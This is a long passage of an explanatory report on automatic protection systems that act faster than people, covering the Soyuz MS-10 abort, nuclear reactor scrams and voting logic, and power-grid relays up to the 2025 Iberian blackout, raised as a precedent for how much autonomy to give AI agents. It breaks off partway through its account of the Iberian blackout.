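# Automatic Protection That Acts Faster Than People Can, and What It Implies for AI Agents

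## What automatic protection is and why people are too slow for it

Automatic protection is the use of devices that detect a dangerous condition and take a set protective action without waiting for human approval. Nuclear reactors, power grids, aircraft, stock exchanges, cars, missile batteries and computer networks all have it in some form. It is usually installed because the danger grows faster than a person can notice it, choose a response and carry it out. This reason fits some cases better than others, since some devices act within milliseconds, others have seconds or minutes, and a few only tell a person what to do. The argument from speed is now also relevant to general-purpose AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and choose their own steps towards a goal across many kinds of task. Whether the older devices are a precedent for giving such agents autonomy depends on what the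 designers of those devices allowed them to do.

The Soyuz launch of 11 October 2018 is a clear example of the fast kind. The rocket was carrying the Russian cosmonaut Alexey Ovchinin and the NASA astronaut Nick Hague towards the International Space Station. It began to drop its four spent boosters 117.80 seconds into the flight. According to *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* (Bergin, 2018), a faulty sensor failed to open the valves that should have pushed one booster clear, so the booster slid down the rocket's core and ruptured a tank. The collision knocked the rocket more than seven degrees off course. The flight computer detected the tilt, shut the rocket down and commanded the escape at about 121.57 seconds. Thrusters pulled the capsule free 0.05 seconds later.

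Hague told an interviewer, TASS reported, that the first thing he really noticed was "being shaken fairly violently side to side", followed by an alarm and a light. *What It Felt Like to Be Aboard the Failed Rocket Launch* (Bartels, 2018) traced the shaking to the capsule separating from the rocket, so Hague had taken the rescue for the start of the emergency. Television pictures show both men jolted a little earlier, at staging, but a Soyuz crew can expect a jolt there, and Hague had never flown before. "It was over almost before it started," he said in a second article by Bartels, *NASA Astronaut Nick Hague 'Rolls with Punches' After Harrowing Soyuz Launch Failure*. The crew did not make the decision to leave the rocket, but they still had to check the capsule's orientation and valves, talk to the rescue teams and brace for about 6.7 g.

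### The basic terms

A *trip* is the moment a protective device acts. The *setpoint* is the measured value, fixed in advance, at which it trips. On the Soyuz, judging by Bergin's account, a tilt of about seven degrees served as the setpoint. The nuclear industry also calls a reactor trip a "scram", which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes as the rapid insertion of control rods that stop the chain reaction.

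A protective device can fail in two ways. A *missed trip* is a failure to act when there is danger. At the Hanford N Reactor in Washington State, according to the *Investigation of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970*, the safety system sent a scram (emergency shutdown) signal, but not all the rods went in. A separate backup system then started automatically and shut the reactor down. A *false trip* is action when there is no danger, such as a car automatically braking hard on an empty road.

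A system's *safe state* is a condition, known in advance, in which it can be left without serious harm. For many industrial machines that state is "off", but an aeroplane in flight has no safe state that simple. A device is *fail-safe* when a fault in the device itself leads to the safe state. The standard example is a spring that shuts a fuel valve as soon as the power fails. The Soyuz separation valves were not fail-safe, because a broken sensor left them closed when they needed to be open for safety.

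*Authority* is how much a device may do: which actions it may take, how strongly, how often, and whether a person can override it. Designers can limit it precisely. NASA's *Launch Escape Subsystem* describes the emergency detection system on the Apollo rockets, which worked only from the release of the umbilical until 100 seconds after liftoff. It could start an abort by itself only if it was set to automatic and certain conditions occurred, such as excessive vehicle rates or the loss of two booster engines. The crew could also abort by hand.

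### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment when action still helps. If a person needs longer than that to detect the sign, decide and act, a designer can automate the response, slow the danger down or accept the harm.

Researchers have measured human reaction time most thoroughly in drivers. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) summarises a German review of 160 sources, which found that a driver who expects to brake needs about 0.7 seconds to react and a surprised one needs 1.0 to 1.5. Processing the information takes about 0.45 seconds of that on average, and moving the foot to the pedal takes another 0.15 to 0.3. *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator* (Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová, 2022) reports a mean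 of 0.73 seconds for thirty attentive young drivers when an animal ran across the road, and cites 1.4 to 1.8 seconds for inattentive drivers.

People supervising a machine have a similar range of response times. Trained test drivers of self-driving cars took control an average of 0.83 to 0.84 seconds after a failure alert, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, which analyzes 652 such failures at Google and Mercedes-Benz. That figure leaves out the time needed to perceive the danger, because the alert had already signaled it. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), perceiving and reacting together took an average of 2.63 seconds. Road designers allow 2.5 seconds, a deliberately cautious assumption, according to *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*.

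A fraction of a second can decide whether a driver avoids a crash. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead, the driver has 32 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, to start braking. A driver with a foot ready who reacts in 0.7 seconds stops in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the obstacle at about 45 kilometres an hour.

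All of these figures are for one familiar movement in response to one obvious sign. Working out what has gone wrong in a complicated plant takes far longer. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), that safety systems should start automatically for all fast-acting faults, "typically less than 30 minutes". This allowance gives operators time to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan before anything depends on them. Under the guide, engineering models of the fault give the time available, while task analysis, simulation or observation gives the time operators need. Western European regulators count from the event that starts the fault, whereas ONR counts from the moment the operators become aware of it. ONR also accepts that simpler facilities, with fewer possible faults to tell apart, may have grounds for dropping the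 30-minute assumption.

### When acting beats waiting

People are too slow to make the decision, so a machine makes it. The evidence at that moment is nearly always uncertain, and a simple rule from decision theory covers when the machine should act.

Let *p* be the probability, given everything the sensors show, that the danger is real. Let C_false be the cost of a false trip and C_miss the cost of a missed one. If the device acts, it does harm only when there was no danger, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it holds back, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × C_false is smaller than *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to:

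*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If an unnecessary shutdown of a chemical plant loses $200,000 of production and an explosion would cost $50 million, the protective device should trip when the probability of an explosion exceeds 0.2 / 50.2, or about 0.4%. At a probability of 1%, tripping costs $198,000 on average and waiting costs $500,000, so the device should trip. At 0.1%, tripping costs $199,800 and waiting costs $50,000, so it should not. At the threshold, about 250 of every 251 trips are false, yet tripping costs no more on average than waiting. A long record of false trips is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that the device is badly designed.

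Most protective devices never compute *p*. An engineer works out beforehand which reading of temperature, current or tilt corresponds to the threshold and uses it as the setpoint. Moving the setpoint to reduce false trips increases missed ones, and vice versa. Reducing both takes better evidence, for instance from several sensors that vote. The same reading also deserves less weight where the danger is rarer.

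The rule assumes that a timely trip prevents all of the harm. If the shutdown in the example worked only half the time, the threshold would roughly double, to about 0.8%. The rule also requires an estimate of C_false, which is easy to make when stopping is harmless but hard when stopping is itself dangerous. Aborting a sound Soyuz would have lost the mission and put two people through a rough descent, which is a good reason to require a large tilt before aborting.

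A third option is to wait, look again or ask someone. This is often the best option while the time budget lasts, because new evidence can move *p* well away from the threshold. With a short time budget, this option is unavailable.

### The case for giving the machine the last word

Engineers who study how people work with machines have long held that a person should keep final authority. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens allowed an exception in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Parasuraman and his colleagues advised keeping a person involved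 in choosing the action, but they allowed high automation of that choice when nobody has time to respond.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares automatic braking with a warning when a driver has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning also requires the driver to respond. If the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the inaction 99% of the time, automatic braking succeeds in about 94% of such cases. If 70% of drivers respond to the warning, it succeeds in about 66%.

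The ranking is true almost by construction, since multiplying by another probability can only lower the result. It does not prove that braking is worth its errors. Warning and braking produce false trips equally often in the model, but a false braking is worse because the car behind may run into the one that stopped. The same paper also describes a less obvious advantage of automatic brakes. They can wait until the last moment to judge the situation, when the computer has more information and makes fewer false trips. A warning has to come earlier because the driver needs a second or so to react.

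Inagaki and Sheridan also report simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with other colleagues, using a computer that made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change and could not be overridden, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they failed to do but will resist one that stops them from doing what they want to do. As a compromise, they propose a steering wheel that stiffens but that a determined driver can still turn.

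People who supervise automatic systems are known to lose skill and attention. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed both among the things a designer should check before automating. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers supervising automated speed control and steering braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers when the system ignored a braking car, though another found that drivers who knew the system's limits could match manual times. They also ran a simulator study that put 32 people in a partly automated car that braked for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden the braking, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the group had received the explanation given in the car's manual. The sample was small and driving a simulator differs from driving on a road, but the result suggests that people who are allowed to override a system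 may still be unable to do it.

People's attention probably suffers most where automation takes over routine work, as in driving. A reactor's trip system goes months without acting and takes over none of the operators' routine work, but they do lose practice at shutting the reactor down by hand.

### Three arrangements of person and machine

In the fastest cases, the machine acts alone and people find out afterwards, as happened in the Soyuz escape. Under UK nuclear guidance, operators should be able to start a safety system but not negate a correct action it has taken.

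In other systems, the machine acts unless a person stops it. This is called supervised automatic mode. It is a compromise between speed and control only if the person has enough time to notice a mistake, decide what to do and intervene. Otherwise the machine in effect acts alone, and the person supervising it may still get the blame.

In the third arrangement the machine instructs a person, as when an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb. The machine detects the danger and decides what to do, which saves most of the time, and a trained person carries out one rehearsed movement. The available time must still cover that movement, and the person must trust the instruction enough to act without checking it.

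All three came into use because somebody judged that people were too slow for at least part of the job. Defenders of such automation usually argue that it controls only a few actions, that people fixed its setpoints in advance, and that its faults lead to a safe state. The question for each of the seven cases is whether this has stayed true or whether the automation's scope grew once it was in place.

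## Nuclear reactors: the automatic shutdown

Of the seven cases, the reactor shutdown system comes closest to the defenders' description. It has one main action, engineers set the conditions for that action in advance, and a loss of power triggers it. But the system has failed in practice, and a successful shutdown removes only part of the danger.

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction, which neutrons carry from one atom to the next. Control rods absorb neutrons, and a scram puts all the rods into the core within a few seconds.

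### From the sensor to the falling rods

The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), follows a scram from beginning to end in one common American reactor design. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. Four sensors, each with its own wiring and power supply, measure that pressure. Each sensor sends its signal to an electronic switch, which compares it with a setpoint, 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar) in the manual's example. A sensor and its switch make up a *channel*.

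When the pressure reaches the setpoint, the switch turns its output off. That releases a relay in each of two separate logic circuits. Once two of the four channels have switched off, each logic circuit stops the current to a coil that has been holding a circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens. The two breakers sit one after the other on the line that powers the rod drives, so either can cut the power alone. The magnets holding the rods then release them, and gravity pulls them into the core.

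Pressure is only one of the triggers. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* lists 16 representative trip signals, including low coolant flow, low water in a steam generator and a turbine shutdown. The most direct is neutron flux, a measure of the neutrons moving through the core, which shows how much power the reactor is producing. In one four-channel system described by the NRC, the reactor trips at 109.0% of indicated full power. That system uses neutron flux because some power surges develop too fast for temperature and pressure readings to reveal them.

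A few setpoints change during operation. In the US-APWR, a digital design that Mitsubishi developed for the American market, the protection computers continuously recalculate the limit on how much the water may heat up as it crosses the core, using a formula that engineers chose beforehand. According to the NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*, the limit depends on pressure, average temperature and how evenly the core is producing power.

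The shutdown is fail-safe because the rods stay up only while current flows. A cut wire, a failed power supply or a burnt-out relay coil has the same effect as a real alarm. According to the NRC's *Issue 90*, the design "leans strongly towards a fail-safe direction". But this covers only faults that interrupt the current. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* (Lochbaum 2013) gives an example that it does not cover, a miscalibrated water-level sensor that does not trip until the water is below the fuel. A breaker that jams shut is another.

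The same protection system also starts emergency cooling, but to do that it has to switch relays on rather than off, and the pumps need electricity. A power cut will shut down a Westinghouse reactor without cooling it.

### The arithmetic of voting

Engineers call the two-out-of-four arrangement *voting*. It is meant to reduce both missed trips and false trips. Suppose that each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing to respond to a real danger and a 0.01 probability of signalling a danger that does not exist, and that the channels fail independently.

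A two-out-of-four system misses a trip only if at least three channels fail. There are four ways to choose three channels out of four, so the probability is:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

It trips falsely if at least two channels give a false signal. There are six ways to choose two out of four, and the cases with three or four false signals add very little:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

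The same method gives the figures for other arrangements:

| Channels needed for a trip | Missed trips per million | False trips per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 of 2 | 100 | 19,900 |
| 2 of 2 | 19,900 | 100 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 592 |

Four channels also let technicians test the system while the reactor runs. They put the channel under test into its tripped state, so a trip in any one of the other three will shut down the reactor. During the test, the chance of a missed trip falls to about one in a million, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 3%, some fifty times normal.

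The weak assumption is that the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1% of channel failures have a cause that disables all four channels together, such as a wrong calibration procedure. That adds 100 missed trips per million (0.01 × 0.01) to the 4 from independent failures, so common causes account for about 96% of missed trips. Two more identical channels would prevent nearly all of the 4 but none of the 100. Common causes raise the false-trip figure only slightly, from about 6 in ten thousand to about 7.

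The records of real reactors show the same pattern. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) reviewed about 15,000 events at American Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. It used the failure rates of the shutdown system's parts to estimate that the whole automatic system would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 5.7. Common-cause failures made up about 95% of that estimate. Nearly half of the total came from a single pair of circuit cards, one in each logic circuit, that cut the current to the breaker coils. In 1989, maintenance disabled both cards at one plant, but the reactor was already shut down, and staff found the fault before it returned to power.

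For reactors from another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, the NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* puts the common-cause share at about 99%. Across all manufacturers, it attributes 80% of common-cause events to ordinary wear and parts drifting out of specification, 7% to design and manufacturing, and 6% to human error. Most of these events involved partial degradation and would not have stopped a scram. Staff found nearly all component failures through tests or routine inspection rounds, and only two when a reactor needed to trip.

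### Salem and Browns Ferry

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up after refuelling when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The logic sent the trip signal to both breakers, and neither opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. The next day, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, NRC inspectors discovered that the same thing had happened on 22 February. The operators had quickly tripped the reactor by hand that time too, which kept it safe but hid the failure of the automatic trip, and nobody had noticed the failure when the plant restarted two days later.

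The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to improper maintenance, which caused excessive wear in the devices that release the breakers when current stops. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that the maintenance had turned lubricating oil into something like glue. Either breaker alone could have shut the reactor down, but both had received the same bad maintenance.

The manual trip worked because each breaker had a second release, the *shunt trip*, which opens the breaker when it receives current. At Salem, only the operators' switch activated it. The NRC therefore required plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. It also required tests after maintenance and an analysis of every unplanned shutdown before a restart. The NRC had already sent plants bulletins about closely related breaker problems in 1977 and 1979.

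At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the failure came later in the shutdown sequence. Unit 3 there is a boiling-water reactor, in which water pressure pushes the rods up into the core from below. On 28 June 1980 the operators reduced power to 35% and pressed the scram buttons, but 76 of the 185 rods stopped short of full insertion. A second attempt six minutes later left 59 rods partly out, and a third, two minutes after that, left 47. After another six minutes an automatic scram fully inserted all of them. The episode took nearly 15 minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

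Water has to drain from one side of each rod's piston for the rod to move, and half of the rods drained into the same pipe and tank. Investigators never proved the cause, but most accept that something blocked the drain. The operators' buttons could not get around the problem, because the manual and automatic scrams relied on the same plumbing. At Salem, the manual scram did not depend on the component that broke, so the operators could shut down the reactor after the automatic system failed.

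Eide and colleagues estimated that a manual scram, which provides such a second route, reduces the failure probability of the Westinghouse system by about 75%, mainly because it bypasses the vulnerable circuit cards. In the Combustion Engineering plants, the reduction ranged from 13% to 78%, depending on the design, although they assumed in every case that operators would fail only once in a hundred tries.

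### The 1984 rule and its backup systems

Engineers call this kind of failure an *anticipated transient without scram*, meaning that a disturbance designers expect during a plant's life, such as a pump stopping, occurs and the reactor fails to shut down automatically. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US regulator's advisory committee, warned in 1969 that a common cause could disable the shutdown system. Regulators and industry spent the 1970s arguing over how rare such accidents needed to be and whether existing reactors were safe enough. In 1973 the regulator set a target of no more than one serious accident of this type in ten million reactor-years, and in 1978 the NRC relaxed it to one in a million. Some experts thought existing reactors were a thousand times worse than the relaxed target, while others thought they already met it comfortably.

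The NRC adopted its rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. It requires equipment to limit the damage if a scram fails. Pressurised-water reactors must have a separate system, built from different equipment, that starts backup cooling water to the steam generators and stops the turbine. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants also need a second scram system built from different equipment. Boiling-water reactors need another way of driving in the rods, an automatic stop for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system that injects a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons as the rods do.

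The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the rule "too little, too late". The group argues that the fixes ordered after Browns Ferry and Salem had already made scrams more reliable, and that unplanned shutdowns were falling anyway, from an average of 8 per reactor in 1980 to fewer than 2 by 1992. The NRC concluded in 2003 that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

The later data support part of the criticism. Eide and colleagues attribute the breakers' better performance to the automatic shunt trip and improved maintenance, both of which came out of the Salem review. But the rule's main purpose is to protect the plant when the scram fails, and a better scram record doesn't show how well it does that. With two shutdowns a year and a failure probability of 2.2 in 100,000, the automatic scram would fail about 4 times in 100,000 reactor-years. The relaxed target allows 0.1 serious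 accidents over the same period. Operators tripping the reactor by hand would reduce the 4 failures to about 1. The remaining tenfold reduction has to come from backup equipment and from the failed scrams that would do little harm, so the case for the diverse systems still looks good.

Digital protection systems make diversity more important, because identical software in every channel can contain the same error. The US-APWR design has an analogue, hard-wired backup that can start the urgent safety functions if a common cause disables all the digital systems. Operators also have switches that bypass the computers and act directly on the breakers.

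### Thirty minutes for the operators

British and international guidance relies on automatic systems for the first half hour after a fault and on operators after that. ONR's 30-minute figure is a design rule meant to make companies install cooling tanks and pumps large enough to work without operators' help. It is not based on measurements of how long operators take to respond. The reasoning behind the rule is that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after a fault, when alarms are sounding and nobody yet understands the situation.

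Operators may still act sooner. If a safety system fails, they can try to restore it or bring the plant to a safe state another way, as the Salem crew did within half a minute. The rule only prevents designers from relying on them to do so.

ONR accepts less than 30 minutes for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and stopping is always the right response. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

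A scram sometimes only gives operators more time to fix a fault. The NRC's *Issue 90* describes a malfunction that slowly dilutes the boron dissolved in a reactor's cooling water. Early in a fuel cycle, the control rods alone cannot keep the reactor shut down once the boron is gone, so operators still have to stop the dilution and restore the boron after a scram.

### Decay heat and Fukushima

A scram stops the splitting of atoms, but the fragments of atoms already split go on decaying and giving off heat. No control rod can stop this *decay heat*. A standard approximation for a reactor that has run steadily for a time *T* gives the heat at time *t* after shutdown, both in seconds, as a fraction of full power:

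0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

After a year of running, a reactor's decay heat is about 6.4% of its full thermal power one second after the scram, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. In a reactor with a thermal power of 2,400 megawatts, roughly the size of Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, 1.1% is about 26 megawatts. That is enough to boil away about 40 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure.

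Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Without power the operators could not keep the cores cool, and the fuel in all three reactors melted over the following days.

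In Unit 1, a fail-safe feature worked against the operators. The reactor had an *isolation condenser*, a tank of water above the core that could remove decay heat without pumps. A circuit monitored the condenser's pipes for breaks. It was wired to close the condenser's valves if it lost power, because without power it could not detect a leak. When the flood cut off the batteries, the circuit signaled the valves to close, and the condenser removed little heat after that. Closing the valves is the right response to a broken pipe but the wrong one for an overheating core, so the designers had no setting that was safe for both. This report returns to that problem in its discussion of safe states.

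The automatic scram worked within seconds, so the accident does not count against automating it. But a scram only stops the chain reaction, which is a single act with a clear end. People then had to remove the decay heat through days of pumping, repairs and improvisation, in the dark and with most of their instruments out of action.

### Autonomous operation and the protection system

American regulators are now considering reactors that would run with fewer operators, or with none on site. The NRC's final rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, eases the need for site-specific operator licensing in defined circumstances, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the agency went further by proposing Part 57 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026)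 lists support for autonomous operations among the proposal's departures from traditional licensing.

The NRC invited comments on its proposed rule until 15 June, covering remote and autonomous operations among other topics, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* says the rule's success will depend partly on the assumptions behind such operations.

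The proposal depends on the small size of these reactors. By the formula above, a microreactor with a thermal power of 5 megawatts gives off only about 54 kilowatts of heat one hour after shutdown, and a suitable design can lose that much through its walls without pumps. Autonomous operation does not require AI, because fixed logic of the kind in a Westinghouse cabinet could run a simple reactor unattended. AI would fit more naturally in the control system, which adjusts power and keeps the plant steady in normal operation.

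Nuclear engineers have long had a reason to keep that equipment apart from the protection system. In 1958, a failure in instruments that served both purposes caused an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho. Stephen Hanauer, a member of the regulator's advisory committee, pressed for separation in 1966 and 1967. In Westinghouse plants, the control system may read signals from the protection channels, but only through isolating amplifiers, and those signals never return to the protection side. The US-APWR's shutdown logic only compares readings with setpoints and counts votes. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the engineering standard for reactor safety systems, which also requires those systems to be independent of others.

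Because the protection system is separate from the control system, it would still shut down a large reactor that an AI system was running badly. The AI could not prevent a scram, but it could cause many more than a good operator would, and each one leaves decay heat to remove. An unattended reactor needs this separation even more, because it would lose the manual scram that cuts the Westinghouse failure estimate by three quarters. Its designers would have to replace the operator's switch with a second automatic route that shares as few parts as possible with the first.

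## Power grids: protective relays and the 2025 Iberian blackout

A reactor's protection system guards one machine, which the grid can usually do without for a while. Protecting a power line is harder, because the relays can only disconnect the line from a network that is still using it.

A *protective relay* measures the current in a line, transformer or generator, and often the voltage too, and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault. Most faults on lines are short circuits, for instance where lightning jumps across an insulator or a conductor sags into a tree. The current can then rise to ten times its normal value, enough to damage equipment. Nearby generators cannot deliver their power, so they speed up and can fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a few tenths of a second.

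A relay needs about one cycle of the alternating current to detect a short circuit, and the breaker needs two or three more to separate its contacts and put out the arc. A cycle lasts 20 milliseconds in Europe and 16.7 in North America, so the breaker usually cuts off the fault within 50 to 80 milliseconds. A driver who is expecting to brake takes roughly ten times as long to react.

To open a breaker, the relay has to send current from a battery to a coil, so unlike a reactor's control rods, the breaker does not act when its power fails. Designers accept that a dead battery means a missed trip, and install backup relays at other substations, because breakers that opened at every broken control wire or flat battery would cut off customers needlessly.

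### How heavy load can look like a distant fault

The *distance relay* is the usual choice for long lines. It divides voltage by current to get the impedance in ohms. A line's impedance grows with its length, so during a short circuit the result shows how far away the fault is. On a line with 0.4 ohms per kilometre, a reading of 24 ohms puts the fault 60 kilometres away.

Engineers give the relay several zones. On a 345-kilovolt line 100 kilometres long, with an impedance of 40 ohms, zone 1 covers about the first 80%, up to 32 ohms, and trips at once. It stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 reaches about 20% beyond the far end and waits around a third of a second before tripping. Zone 3 covers the whole next line and waits a second or more, so that the relays closest to the fault can act first.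 If the next line is 250 kilometres long, zone 3 might reach 150 ohms.

Because of that long reach, the relay can respond to a heavily loaded line as if it had a short circuit. On a normal day the line's voltage to earth is 199 kilovolts and it carries perhaps 800 amperes, so the relay calculates a harmless 249 ohms. If other lines fail, the voltage sags to 169 kilovolts and the current climbs to 2,100 amperes, the relay calculates about 81 ohms, the same as for a short circuit 200 kilometres away.

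Relays have some defence against this mistake. In a short circuit the current lags far behind the voltage, by about 85 degrees of the cycle, while under heavy load it lags by perhaps 30. A common design therefore has a shorter reach for load, equal to the full reach times the cosine of the difference between the two angles:

150 × cos(85° − 30°) ≈ 86 ohms

At 81 ohms, the overloaded line is still inside zone 3, so the relay disconnects it even though it has no fault. If the voltage had not dropped, the same current would have given 95 ohms and the relay would not have tripped.

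A short circuit must be cut off within a fraction of a second, but an overloaded line heats up and sags over minutes, so operators often have time to move the load elsewhere. Zone 3 responds to both short circuits and overloads in one second.

### Dependability and security

Grid engineers call avoiding missed trips *dependability* and avoiding false trips *security*. Important lines usually have two separate relays, and either can open the breaker. This one-out-of-two arrangement, also shown in the reactor table, favours dependability.

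The preference for dependability makes sense because operators run the grid to the *N-1 criterion*, which requires it to survive the loss of any single element. Suppose a missed fault costs $20 million in damage and a false trip costs $20,000, because other lines take over the power. By the decision-theory rule given earlier, the relay should trip whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1%.

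When several lines are already out, one more false trip might have a 1% chance of starting a blackout that costs $5 billion. That makes its average cost $50 million and raises the threshold to about 71%. A missed fault also costs more in these conditions, so the true threshold would be somewhat lower, but still hundreds of times the usual one. A relay with a fixed setpoint does not make this adjustment because it has no information about how many other lines are out.

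False trips on a grid are also not independent. When one line trips, its power shifts to neighbouring lines and pushes their readings closer to their own setpoints, much as a halt on one stock exchange can move selling to another. High voltage or low frequency can also reach thousands of devices at once, like the common causes that defeat voting in a reactor. Thousands of relays can therefore bring down the grid together even if each one correctly protects its own equipment. Generator owners also have an incentive to favour tripping, because they pay for a burnt-out machine themselves but share the cost of a blackout with everyone else.

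### The North American blackout of 2003

This happened on 14 August 2003, after Ohio had already lost several lines, partly because of overgrown trees. At 16:05:57, a relay's backup zone disconnected the overloaded Sammis-Star line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, concluded in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that the installed protection and controls could hardly have stopped the cascade after that.

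Many of the key lines that tripped over the next five minutes did so because their relays "responded to overloads rather than faults", according to the investigators' findings reproduced in a PDHonline course text. The speed of these trips helped the failure spread beyond the Cleveland-Akron area. The investigators added that nobody had designed the relay settings in the Northeast to limit a cascade. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

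NERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability* (2008) set out the rule that followed. Owners must choose one of thirteen criteria for each line. Under the first, the relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal current rating, calculated with voltage at 85% of normal and current lagging voltage by 30 degrees. If the line in the example is rated at 1,500 amperes, its relay must not trip at or below 2,250 amperes. It would trip at about 1,970, so the owner would have to shorten zone 3 or change its shape.

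The American energy regulator, FERC, approved the rule in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), more than six years after the blackout. According to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*, it also told NERC to write a standard for relays that can distinguish a fault from a stable power swing, a temporary surge of power back and forth between generators. NERC later addressed generators, and its *Proposed Standard PRC-025-1* (2013) warned that those that trip too early make a voltage disturbance worse, because the grid loses their help in controlling voltage.

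### Protection for the whole system

Other automatic devices protect the grid itself. When generation falls short of demand, generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to save their turbines, and the shortage grows. Automatic *load shedding* prevents this by cutting off blocks of customers as the frequency falls past set levels, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes it as a way to avoid total collapse.

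Load shedding can work without a central computer because frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid. Planners can choose the settings together and let each relay act on its own local reading.

Britain used automatic load shedding on 9 August 2019. A lightning strike led to the loss of 1,131 megawatts of generation. The operator was holding 1,000 megawatts of automatic backup, enough to cover the largest single loss. The frequency fell so fast that relays on small generators disconnected another 350 megawatts, according to the British system operator, ESO. This increased the lost generation by about 30%. Load shedding then made up for the loss by cutting off more than a million customers, and the frequency recovered within minutes.

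*Wide-area schemes* measure in one place and act in another. If a certain pair of lines trips, such a scheme may disconnect a power station hundreds of kilometres away within a fraction of a second. Engineers work out these responses beforehand by simulation. The scheme can prevent a collapse that no local relay could detect, but it depends on communication links and on simulations that still match the grid. It also controls much more than a local relay does, so one false trip can disconnect a whole power station.

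### Iberia, 28 April 2025

High voltage caused the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal, and this machinery was not built to handle it. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026.

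Voltage depends on *reactive power*, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors twice in each cycle. Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, and producing it raises voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it and so raises voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that this is why operators sometimes switch lines off at night.

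Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that morning. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage control, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Few of these stations were in the south-west, where most of the renewable plants were. Just after noon the grid began to oscillate, first for about five minutes because of one plant's faulty controls, then for three minutes in a known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe.

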